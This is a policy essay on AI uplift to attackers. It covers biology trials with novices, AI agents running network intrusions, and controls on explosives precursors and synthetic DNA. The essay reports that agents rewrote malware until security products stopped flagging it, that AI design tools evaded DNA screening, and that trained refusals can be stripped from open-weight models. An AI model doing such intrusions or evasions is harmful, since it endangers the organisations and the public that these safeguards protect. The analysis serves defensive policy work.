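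A virologist with a high-containment laboratory is not an asymmetric threat, and help with writing grant applications faster is modest uplift. Anthropic doesn't present the cases as a sign that a biological attack is near, but it says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models.

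### What happens when volunteers try

Researchers have done most of their uplift trials in biology, where waiting for real cases would be reckless. RAND, an American research organization, published the best-known early trial in January 2024. Small teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

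This result is limited evidence that chatbots add nothing, though people still cite it for that claim. The study tested the models of 2023, and with about a dozen teams it could have detected only a very large difference. It also tested planning on paper rather than laboratory work, the stage at which Aum's biological weapons had failed.

Two trials from early 2026 distinguish much better between performance on paper and performance in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Oddly, the models often did better alone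 than when novices used them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned them to work with either language models or only the internet on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

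| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few participants finished that the headline result is weak evidence either way. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to reliably detect even a doubling from 6.6%. The individual tasks are somewhat more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.6. If the true factor were 1.4, AI would nearly triple an attacker's chance of completing three such steps in a row.

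The two trials fit the idea of tacit knowledge quite well. AI made novices much better at questions with written answers, and perhaps a little better at hands-on work. The gap could narrow because models have improved since mid-2025 and users can learn to get more out of them. The novices who did worse than the model alone were not using its full ability, and Boko Haram's training sessions were presumably meant to fix that problem.

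Attackers might also hand part of the work to the AI. Scientists increasingly use specialized programs called biological tools to design or analyze proteins and genetic sequences, and operating these programs takes some expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents for RAND and found that they could choose such tools and carry out initial interactions with them. They conclude that agents could lower the expertise needed, and they call for tests of whether agents can complete a design. The study tested the agents by themselves and didn't compare people working with and without them, so it doesn't show how much further a novice would get with their help. Any design would also still require laboratory work.

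### Intrusions that AI agents carry out

Almost every step of breaking into a computer network, from studying the target to copying its data, consists of reading text, writing code and issuing commands, which are the tasks AI agents do best. An agent can therefore carry out the attack itself. Making a bomb requires physical work, so a chatbot can only advise the person doing it.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first large campaign of this kind. A group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organizations and broken into a small number of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They also had to check the results, because Claude's output sometimes included made-up findings.

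By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker was a Russian espionage operation that matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents set up its web addresses, sent phishing emails, watched for people who fell for them and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while the human operators mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

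These agents also checked whether security products could recognize the group's malicious software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software and tested it again until no product flagged it. This weakens the argument by Hutchins and colleagues that defenders can learn from each failed attempt. If rebuilding tools takes almost no effort, a defender who recognizes last month's tool has learned very little. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it adds "at least in theory". Defenders can still learn what an intruder finds harder to change, such as its choice of victims and its behavior once inside, and they can use AI agents too.

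The criminals in the report were at least as quick. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, they went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

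Across these operations, people still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents returned, neither of which takes much technical skill. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the ability to organize AI agents now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

There was no control group here either. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and Anthropic's view that such campaigns would recently have required many skilled people is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. But it is a much easier judgment than the one about Boko Haram, because an investigator can read the logs and see that the agent performed a step, instead of asking a former fighter whether the agent's advice had helped. Help at every step also compounds quickly. If an intruder's chance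 of completing each of seven steps rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all seven rises from less than 1% to about 21%.

### Why experts disagree

Several terrorism scholars think the danger from AI is overstated. They argue that terrorists prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, and past attacks support this. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. It adds that many groups are short of money and technical talent, and that experimenting with new methods exposes them to infiltration. When terrorists innovate, they tend to find new uses for ordinary things. The IRA, for instance, made bomb timers from a pocket device that reminded drivers when their parking would expire.

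Sceptics also point to earlier false alarms. After 2001, governments feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction, and this fear helped justify the invasion of Iraq. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, yet nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organization. Meanwhile, terrorists killed people with knives and trucks. Broekaret and Clarke accept that technology has often amplified what terrorists do, but criticize the habit of assuming that each new technology will transform terrorism.

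People who worry more about AI reply that the record of cases always lags behind what the models can do. Plots take time, investigations take longer, and courts and researchers publish later still. Former Boko Haram members described training that began in 2023. The laboratory trial, published in 2026, used models from mid-2025. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable classes of model. Newer evidence about what models will do comes from tests. In November 2026, for example, US government investigators got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

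The sceptics have strong evidence about what terrorists choose, but it supports less than they sometimes suggest. Chatbots are cheap, easy to get and easy to use, so terrorists' preference for such tools is a reason to expect them to adopt chatbots. Boko Haram used AI to improve its bombs and its small-unit tactics, a change that would not appear in a count of the types of weapon used.

Attack counts are also nearly useless for judging the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by terrorists were 2% a year and AI quadrupled it to 8% (both figures are invented), the chance of three years without such an attack would fall only from 94% to 78%. Three years without one would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had quadrupled the risk.

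The lag argument has the opposite weakness. Like the forecasts of nuclear terrorism that Mueller complained about, it can be used to explain away any lack of evidence, so it needs a date to be testable. If a lag of a year or two is the main reason for the thin record, the cases that become public in 2027 and 2028 should show clearly larger effects, because they'll involve the models of 2026.

Tests of what a model can produce don't resolve the disagreement either, because a viable plan is only one step in an attack, and for simple attacks it was never the hard step. A larger laboratory trial with current models would do more to resolve it than more examples of plots or alarming chatbot answers. Researchers can give volunteers the newest models long before any plot that used them reaches court.

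The sceptics seem right that AI has not transformed terrorism so far, but this is weak evidence that attackers will gain little from models they have barely begun to use. The sceptics' argument also doesn't apply to computer crime, which AI has already transformed.

### Which attackers gain the most

AI lets states do what they could already do, but faster and at larger scale. Russia's spies could break into email accounts before AI, and China's defense researchers could write software for jamming radar. Poorer states may gain more. Anthropic describes a case in Mali in which someone, probably a single consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The government could never have hired the engineers needed for this, but it got much of their work through one subscription.

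The same applies to armed groups that depend on a state sponsor. The 2003 counterterrorism doctrine tried to cut terrorists off from such sponsors. AI can now replace some of the engineers a sponsor would once have sent, as the Yemeni cell's work shows, but it can't replace shipments of parts.

Organized groups such as Boko Haram can ask AI for advice as often as they need. They are well placed to use it because they can train specialists, pay for several accounts and experiment in territory they control, where a failed test doesn't bring the police. The gains that former members described are real but moderate. Most analysts would worry more about such a group seeking a biological weapon than about any lone attacker. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but Boko Haram's use of AI has remained conventional.

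So far, AI has made the biggest difference to criminals who attack computer networks. They can try thousands of times, they lose little when an attempt fails, and AI can do most of the work at nearly every step. They also make money from each success, which can fund more attempts. Their attacks are rarely meant to kill, but a gang that can quickly take control of a company's systems could do serious damage to a hospital or a power company, even without intending to.

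AI's effect on lone attackers is the hardest to judge. They could in principle gain the most, since they start with no colleagues to ask. But they never needed AI for stabbings and shootings, and the trials suggest that it hasn't yet replaced the practical skill that biological weapons require. Some have already gained from using AI to attack computer networks. Anthropic's report describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI services to sustain a campaign against multiple victims. The company judged that this would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

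## Denying materials: explosives, pathogens and synthetic DNA

Anyone who learns from an AI model how to build a bomb or grow a virus still has to obtain the materials, usually from a business that sells them for ordinary uses. Governments have controlled such sales for decades, and American policy on AI and biological weapons now relies heavily on extending similar controls to synthetic DNA.

Under most of these controls, a government lists the dangerous items, often exempting those below a set quantity or concentration, and licenses the people who may hold them. Sellers check who a buyer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense, and they report suspicious orders, thefts and unexplained losses. Lists, licences and checks lower an attacker's chance of completing the acquisition step of the attack chain. Reporting adds the risk that a failed attempt will expose the attacker before they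 can try again.

In the earlier ten-step example, a defender could cancel out all of AI's help by cutting the attacker's chance of succeeding at one other step from 50% to about 12%. Controls on a material can do that only if the material is a good chokepoint. A material is a good chokepoint if few enough companies supply it for officials to inspect them all, attackers have no easy substitute, and the controls do little harm to legitimate buyers.

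Highly enriched uranium does well on all three criteria, but the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria does badly. Amateur biologists make their own broth with bodybuilding supplements, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the think tank Institute for Progress. Restricting sales would therefore stop almost nobody, while burdening biology departments across the country.

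### Explosives and chemical plants

The European Union controls explosives precursors, the chemicals used to make homemade explosives, under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021 and replaced a weaker 2013 law. Members of the public can't buy the most tightly controlled chemicals above a set concentration without a licence, and countries may decline to issue licences. Farmers and businesses can still buy them, but the seller must ask for identification, the buyer's trade and the intended use. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

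Explosives precursors make a poor chokepoint because many shops sell them, one chemical can often replace another, and most buyers want them for ordinary uses such as cleaning pools or fertilizing fields. The evidence that the rules work is accordingly modest. A 2017 European Commission review of the 2013 law found that fewer of the chemicals were on open sale and that sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases. But terrorists made their own explosives for the attacks on Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, while the law was in force.

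The 2019 regulation called for another evaluation by February 2026. The best evidence that denial works would be the number of people who looked into buying the chemicals and gave up. Evaluators can't count those people, though they can count licences, reports and prosecutions.

A determined buyer can defeat this kind of control. Before his attacks in July 2011, the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik registered a farm business, which gave him a plausible reason to buy fertilizer in bulk. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo. He then killed 69 more on the island of Utøya with guns, which even perfect control of fertilizer would not have kept from him.

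The United States' Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which date from 2007, regulated places that held dangerous chemicals rather than shoppers. Plants with enough of any of about 300 listed substances had to report them, and the government classed roughly 3,200 plants as high-risk. These plants had to write security plans, admit inspectors and submit staff names for checks against the terrorist watchlist. Many plants reduced their stocks or switched to other chemicals to escape the rules. This was probably the program's most solid achievement, because it left fewer dangerous chemicals to steal.

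Congress let the program's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023, after a single senator blocked a quick vote to extend it. The lapse is a poor natural experiment because terrorist attacks on American chemical plants were already so rare that even several years without one would be weak evidence about whether the program had worked.

### Resolution 1540 and the Select Agent Program

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed a Pakistani-led network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for the related materials, guard them and control their export. The Council used its binding powers, so the resolution applies even to countries that never joined the weapons treaties.

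The resolution leaves each state to decide which controls are appropriate. A Council committee collects national reports and arranges help for states that ask, but it has no inspectors and can't impose penalties. Its records can show how many countries have passed a law, but not how well they enforce it or whether it has stopped a plot. States have generally done less about biological materials than about nuclear ones, which are rarer and easier to count.

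American controls on pathogens began with the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white supremacist ties who ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection in 1995. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist, and the supplier became suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors convicted him of wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on transfers of dangerous organisms, and extended the rules to possession and use after the anthrax letters killed five people in 2001.

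Under the resulting Select Agent Program, laboratories must register before they work with any listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. Fewer than 300 organizations are registered, so pathogens are a much better chokepoint than fertilizer. Someone like Harris would have great difficulty obtaining a listed pathogen today. But the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, and a licensing system is meant to give such scientists access.

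The program also appears to have made research more expensive. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined published work on anthrax and Ebola. It found that the field grew after 2002 because funding did, but each published paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before. Some of that increase may reflect the rush of new funding rather than the rules. Still, it suggests that select agents meet the third condition for a good chokepoint, little harm to legitimate users, less well than the other conditions.

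The program's larger problem is that attackers may no longer need a registered laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo probably never obtained a dangerous organism, but the US government's 2023 *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* says DNA synthesis has "removed the need to directly access the naturally occurring agents".

### Twenty years of voluntary DNA screening

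Companies make DNA to order from a genetic sequence the customer sends, then post it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York used this service to build working poliovirus without starting from live virus, and one of them said the work was a warning that terrorists could do the same. The DNA cost $300,000 then, and IFP puts the price today at less than $1,000.

Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA security, wrote the field guide, so they have a stake in the subject. But they say they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, before choosing it. About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and nobody can easily make it at home. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic virus requires it, whichever virus the attacker chooses.

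Suppliers can also infer much more about a buyer's purpose from an order for DNA than from an order for fertilizer. Breivik's fertilizer looked the same as any farmer's, but a supplier that receives an order for part of the smallpox genome can recognize the sequence.

DNA companies noticed this risk before governments did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how, after the 2001 attacks, one firm began testing software that compared orders with the genomes of listed pathogens. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* embarrassed the industry by ordering a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen every order, have an expert review any match, check the customer and keep records for eight years.

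The US government issued voluntary guidance along similar lines in 2010. Suppliers were to look for stretches of 200 or more DNA letters that best matched a listed pathogen. Officials left out short single strands, known as oligos, because they are much harder to turn into a working virus. In effect, they were relying partly on attackers' lack of skill to prevent the misuse of oligos.

A 2015 review found that most suppliers were following the guidance, according to Epstein and colleagues. Coverage was never complete, though, and red-team tests later found that many companies would ship material they should have questioned. The main reason is that a company that screens pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, and competitors that don't screen can charge less. Software can check sequences almost for free, but checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a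 human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so a human check could cost 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%. AI may therefore make screening cheaper as well as more necessary.

Lists have also caused trouble. In 2004 Congress made unauthorized synthesis of smallpox a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but the law's definition of the virus arguably included the harmless relative used as the smallpox vaccine. Government advisers called for the law's repeal two years later. Later policies have tried to list sequences by what they do rather than by source organism. This is meant to catch dangerous genes from unlisted organisms and let through harmless genes from listed ones, but biologists often can't reliably tell which genes are dangerous. A detailed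 public list would also help attackers find dangerous sequences.

### From guidance to the policy of November 2026

The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding and presented the change as AI policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI, aiming to limit AI's dangers in biology while keeping its benefits. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders and checked customers. But suppliers only had to declare that they did so, and the government never produced the tests that would have checked them.

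The requirements were due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months.

The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, gives the fullest account in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least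 eight years. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027.

| | Whom it binds | Shortest sequence screened | Who checks the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | nobody | 200 | nobody |
| 2023 guidance | nobody | 50 | nobody |
| 2024 framework | federally funded buyers | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | suppliers themselves |
| NSTM-6 | federally funded buyers | 50 | NIST |

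NIST's role is probably the biggest improvement. It will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and red-team both screeners and suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve. Under the older guidance, companies had to make the uncomfortable decision of whether to report a customer themselves.

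NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A certified machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Without this rule, a buyer could make one legitimate-looking purchase of a machine instead of many suspicious purchases of DNA.

The penalties are serious for a university. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud on public funds. But most terrorists don't want federal grants, so these penalties would not affect them.

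### What the policy leaves open

NSTM-6 therefore restricts almost none of the people it is meant to stop. Its value depends on whether suppliers also screen their other customers. A company that has installed a verified screener for federally funded laboratories may find it simplest to screen everyone, and there is some evidence that this happens. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. But NTI points out that nothing requires suppliers to screen private buyers, and that suppliers with only private buyers have little reason to screen at all. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

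Short fragments are another gap. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, that a terrorist could order short pieces from several suppliers and join them up. Lowering the screening cutoff from 200 nucleotides to 50 makes this much more laborious but still possible. At least one free tool can screen pieces as short as 30. But up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make whole genes, and no single company can see the whole of an order split among several.

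In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to spot such related orders. More than twenty years later, the industry has only begun to build one. The delay is understandable, because customers' orders can reveal valuable research and suppliers don't like to share them with competitors. But the clearinghouse matters more as suppliers get better at screening whole genes.

The rules on benchtop synthesizers cover only new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many of those already in use could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require it. For now the number of machines is small and most can't make long sequences, so this gap is less urgent than the others. It will grow if manufacturers sell more capable machines before 2027. In *Our work to secure the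 bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

Gronvall also objects that synthesis isn't the only way to get a dangerous pathogen. An attacker could modify a natural organism instead, and IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint. This is a good argument for keeping the Select Agent Program alongside DNA screening, but a weaker one against screening, because blocking the easier route still helps if the other requires a registered laboratory or a difficult search in nature.

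The policy could also fail for lack of money. NIST has less than a year to write standards, verify screeners and start testing, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who welcomed the policy, told *Science* it was uncertain whether the funds would arrive.

### Congress, Europe and Britain

Only Congress can bind privately funded buyers across the whole American market. In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening and customer checks from every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States. According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the bill includes audits, privacy-preserving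 detection of split orders, and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. A similar bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

Both bills went to committee. They will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the merged bill early in the next Congress. Several DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, have endorsed the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Their support makes sense because a rule for everyone would remove the price advantage of competitors who don't screen.

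In June 2026 the leaders of the main American AI companies asked Congress for such a law in an open letter, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it, as did many scientists and former officials, including Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo. The signatories call the evidence on present-day biological risks from AI "genuinely mixed" but see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. They also want suppliers to record all orders, so that investigators could trace an attack to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious.

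The AI companies were asking for regulation of another industry, and they could benefit from it. DNA suppliers would do the screening, and effective screening could relieve some of the pressure to restrict AI models. That doesn't make the request wrong. The heads of two DNA companies, Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the letter, as did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype. According to the letter, the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

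In December 2025, the European Commission went further than Washington by proposing a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory for every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever funds the research. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of global annual revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

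Britain still relies on guidance that the government can't enforce. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for suppliers and users. British research cited by IFP estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely a biological attack is. The dispute between Bunn and Mueller over nuclear terrorism shows how much plausible estimates of such risks can differ.

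IFP estimates that at least 80% of suppliers must screen both orders and customers for the risk to fall substantially. About a third of gene-length suppliers are Chinese, and China has no national screening policy. If none of them screened, only 67% of suppliers would be screening even if all the others complied. Some large Chinese suppliers, such as BGI, already screen voluntarily. The United States can also influence foreign suppliers through its purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that it buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and think that rules for its whole market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

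### Why materials matter more when knowledge is cheap

Suppose 1,000 people would like to start a pandemic, and 1% of them have the necessary skill or could acquire it. Ten people then try to buy the DNA, and screening that stops 80% of them prevents eight purchases and lets two through. If AI raises the skilled share to 10%, a hundred people try, and the same screening prevents 80 purchases. The numbers are invented, but the chances of success at each step of the attack chain multiply, so when an attacker's chance at the knowledge step rises tenfold, a barrier at the materials step prevents ten times as many plots.

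The same example also shows why screening can't simply replace restrictions on AI. Twenty people now get the DNA, compared with ten before anyone screened. Screening would have to stop 98% of attempts to bring the number back down to two. A physical chokepoint becomes more valuable as knowledge spreads, but the defender may still end up worse off.

Controls on explosives give a rough idea of how well controls on synthetic DNA might work. Recipes for explosives have been easy to find for decades, so prevention already depends heavily on controlling ingredients, and terrorists have often got around those controls or switched to guns, knives and trucks. Controls on synthetic DNA should work better, because it has fewer suppliers and its orders reveal more. Substitution is also less worrying, because a would-be bomber who turns to a truck may kill as many people, whereas someone who gives up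 on a pandemic virus and uses any conventional weapon will kill far fewer. Aum Shinrikyo's move from biological weapons to sarin was a disaster for Tokyo, but an infectious disease could have spread far beyond the city.

This advantage assumes that AI gives attackers knowledge but doesn't help them get past the chokepoint. In 2025 researchers showed that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. Epstein and colleagues report that a patch then caught all but 3%, and early laboratory tests on harmless proteins suggested that the rewritten versions often stopped working. These results are fairly reassuring about the 2023 tools the researchers used. But Monrad and colleagues warned in November 2026 that AI agents may already have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches.

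AI could also weaken screening by helping attackers assemble dangerous sequences from fragments too short to be screened. The 2010 guidance exempted short fragments because few attackers had the skill to assemble them. Monrad and colleagues say that new assembly techniques have already made it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders, and a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work might lower the barrier further. The right length cutoff therefore depends on how capable attackers are, and will probably have to keep falling. NSTM-6 requires a review at least every four years. NTI wants Congress to require one every two years, which seems closer to the pace at which models are changing.

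## Denying knowledge: model access and the attacker's next option

Stolen uranium is missing from its owner's stock, so the owner can notice the loss, and the police can look for the material and sometimes recover it. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place and can make a million more copies for almost nothing. Nobody can count or collect the copies afterwards.

AI models already spread this way. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) points out that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

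Denial is also harder because defenders need much of the same information as attackers. For instance, a software company that fixes a security flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish their code so that anyone can check it, which means they can't easily hide a fix from attackers alone.

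### Export controls on hacking tools

Governments ran into this problem in 2013, when they tried to control the trade in hacking software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its list after the Arab Spring exposed repressive governments using Western software to spy on dissidents. An export control requires the seller to get a licence from its own government but doesn't ban the sale, and each member enforces the list through its own laws.

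The drafters defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat protective measures, and that either extracts data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. They controlled the products that create, deliver and operate it, such as the toolkits that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces and intelligence agencies. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled because they knew that security researchers handle such code every day. But they also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software, and this clause caused much of the trouble.

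A researcher who finds a software flaw often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove it is real, and sends it to the company that has to fix it, which may well be in another country. Under the version of the rules the US Commerce Department proposed in 2015, the researcher might have needed a licence to send the exploit abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague. Commercial products for testing a network's defenses would have needed licences too. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition of intrusion software also covered some of their ordinary protective products, which modify other programs in similar ways.

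Just Security had anticipated this difficulty. People trade exploits both as knowledge of a flaw and as code that uses it, so a rule aimed at the code might also restrict the knowledge.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in March 2016 the US government said it would try to have the controls removed. Changing the list requires every member's agreement, and the members turned down the main American requests that December, according to SecurityWeek. A year later they agreed to narrow the controls. The list now covers software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of software that merely communicated with it. It also exempts technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States adopted the amended controls only in 2021, with an exception that lets most security products go to most countries without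 a licence.

The exemptions helped because they depend on why someone is sharing the code, whereas the original text depended on what the code could do. A researcher can use an exploit to warn the software's maker about a flaw, and a broker can sell the same exploit to a secret police force as a weapon. AI companies have reached a similar conclusion about their most capable models and increasingly ask who the customer is.

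Wassenaar is a limited precedent in other respects. Its controls were meant for companies with offices, export departments and government customers, and they do little about criminals who write their own malicious software or buy it anonymously. The members also took four years to correct a definition, while open-weight AI models tend to catch up with the best hosted ones in less than a year.

### What AI companies can withhold

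AI developers can deny help to attackers at several points, from choosing the training data to protecting the finished model. Different measures stop different people, and most no longer work once the model's weights are public.

| Measure | What it withholds | Whom it mostly stops | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | Specialist knowledge | People who can't find that knowledge elsewhere | Still works, unless someone teaches the model the missing material |
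| Safeguards on a hosted model | Harmful answers | Users of that service | Only trained refusals remain, and users can remove them |
| Customer checks | The least restricted models | People who can't pass as legitimate users | No effect |
| Early access for defenders | New abilities, for a time | Everyone outside the program | No effect |
| Weight security | The model's files | Thieves, including states | Nothing left to protect |

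Removing hazardous data means leaving documents, such as papers on how to make a virus more dangerous, out of the model's training text. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) includes this among seven priorities for keeping AI from helping to create biological weapons. The paper groups it with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge a model already has.

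O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training fairly small models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The filtered models lacked much of the hazardous biological knowledge, did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks, and resisted attempts to retrain them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed. Filtering is the only measure in the table with much hope of limiting an open-weight model. The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone included it in the question, so an attacker who can find the right papers could give them to the model, and a terrorist with a doctorate in virology would lose much less than a novice. Filtering also suits biology better than computer security, because a model that writes good software has already learned most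 of what it needs to find flaws in software.

Safeguards on a hosted model deny users its answers rather than the knowledge itself, and they can be partial. In the bird flu case, for example, Anthropic's filters blocked only its stronger models from answering. Testing is needed to show how well such safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. Developers of specialized biological tools have fewer options, since *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, found that software barriers built into those tools are ineffective against today's AI agents.

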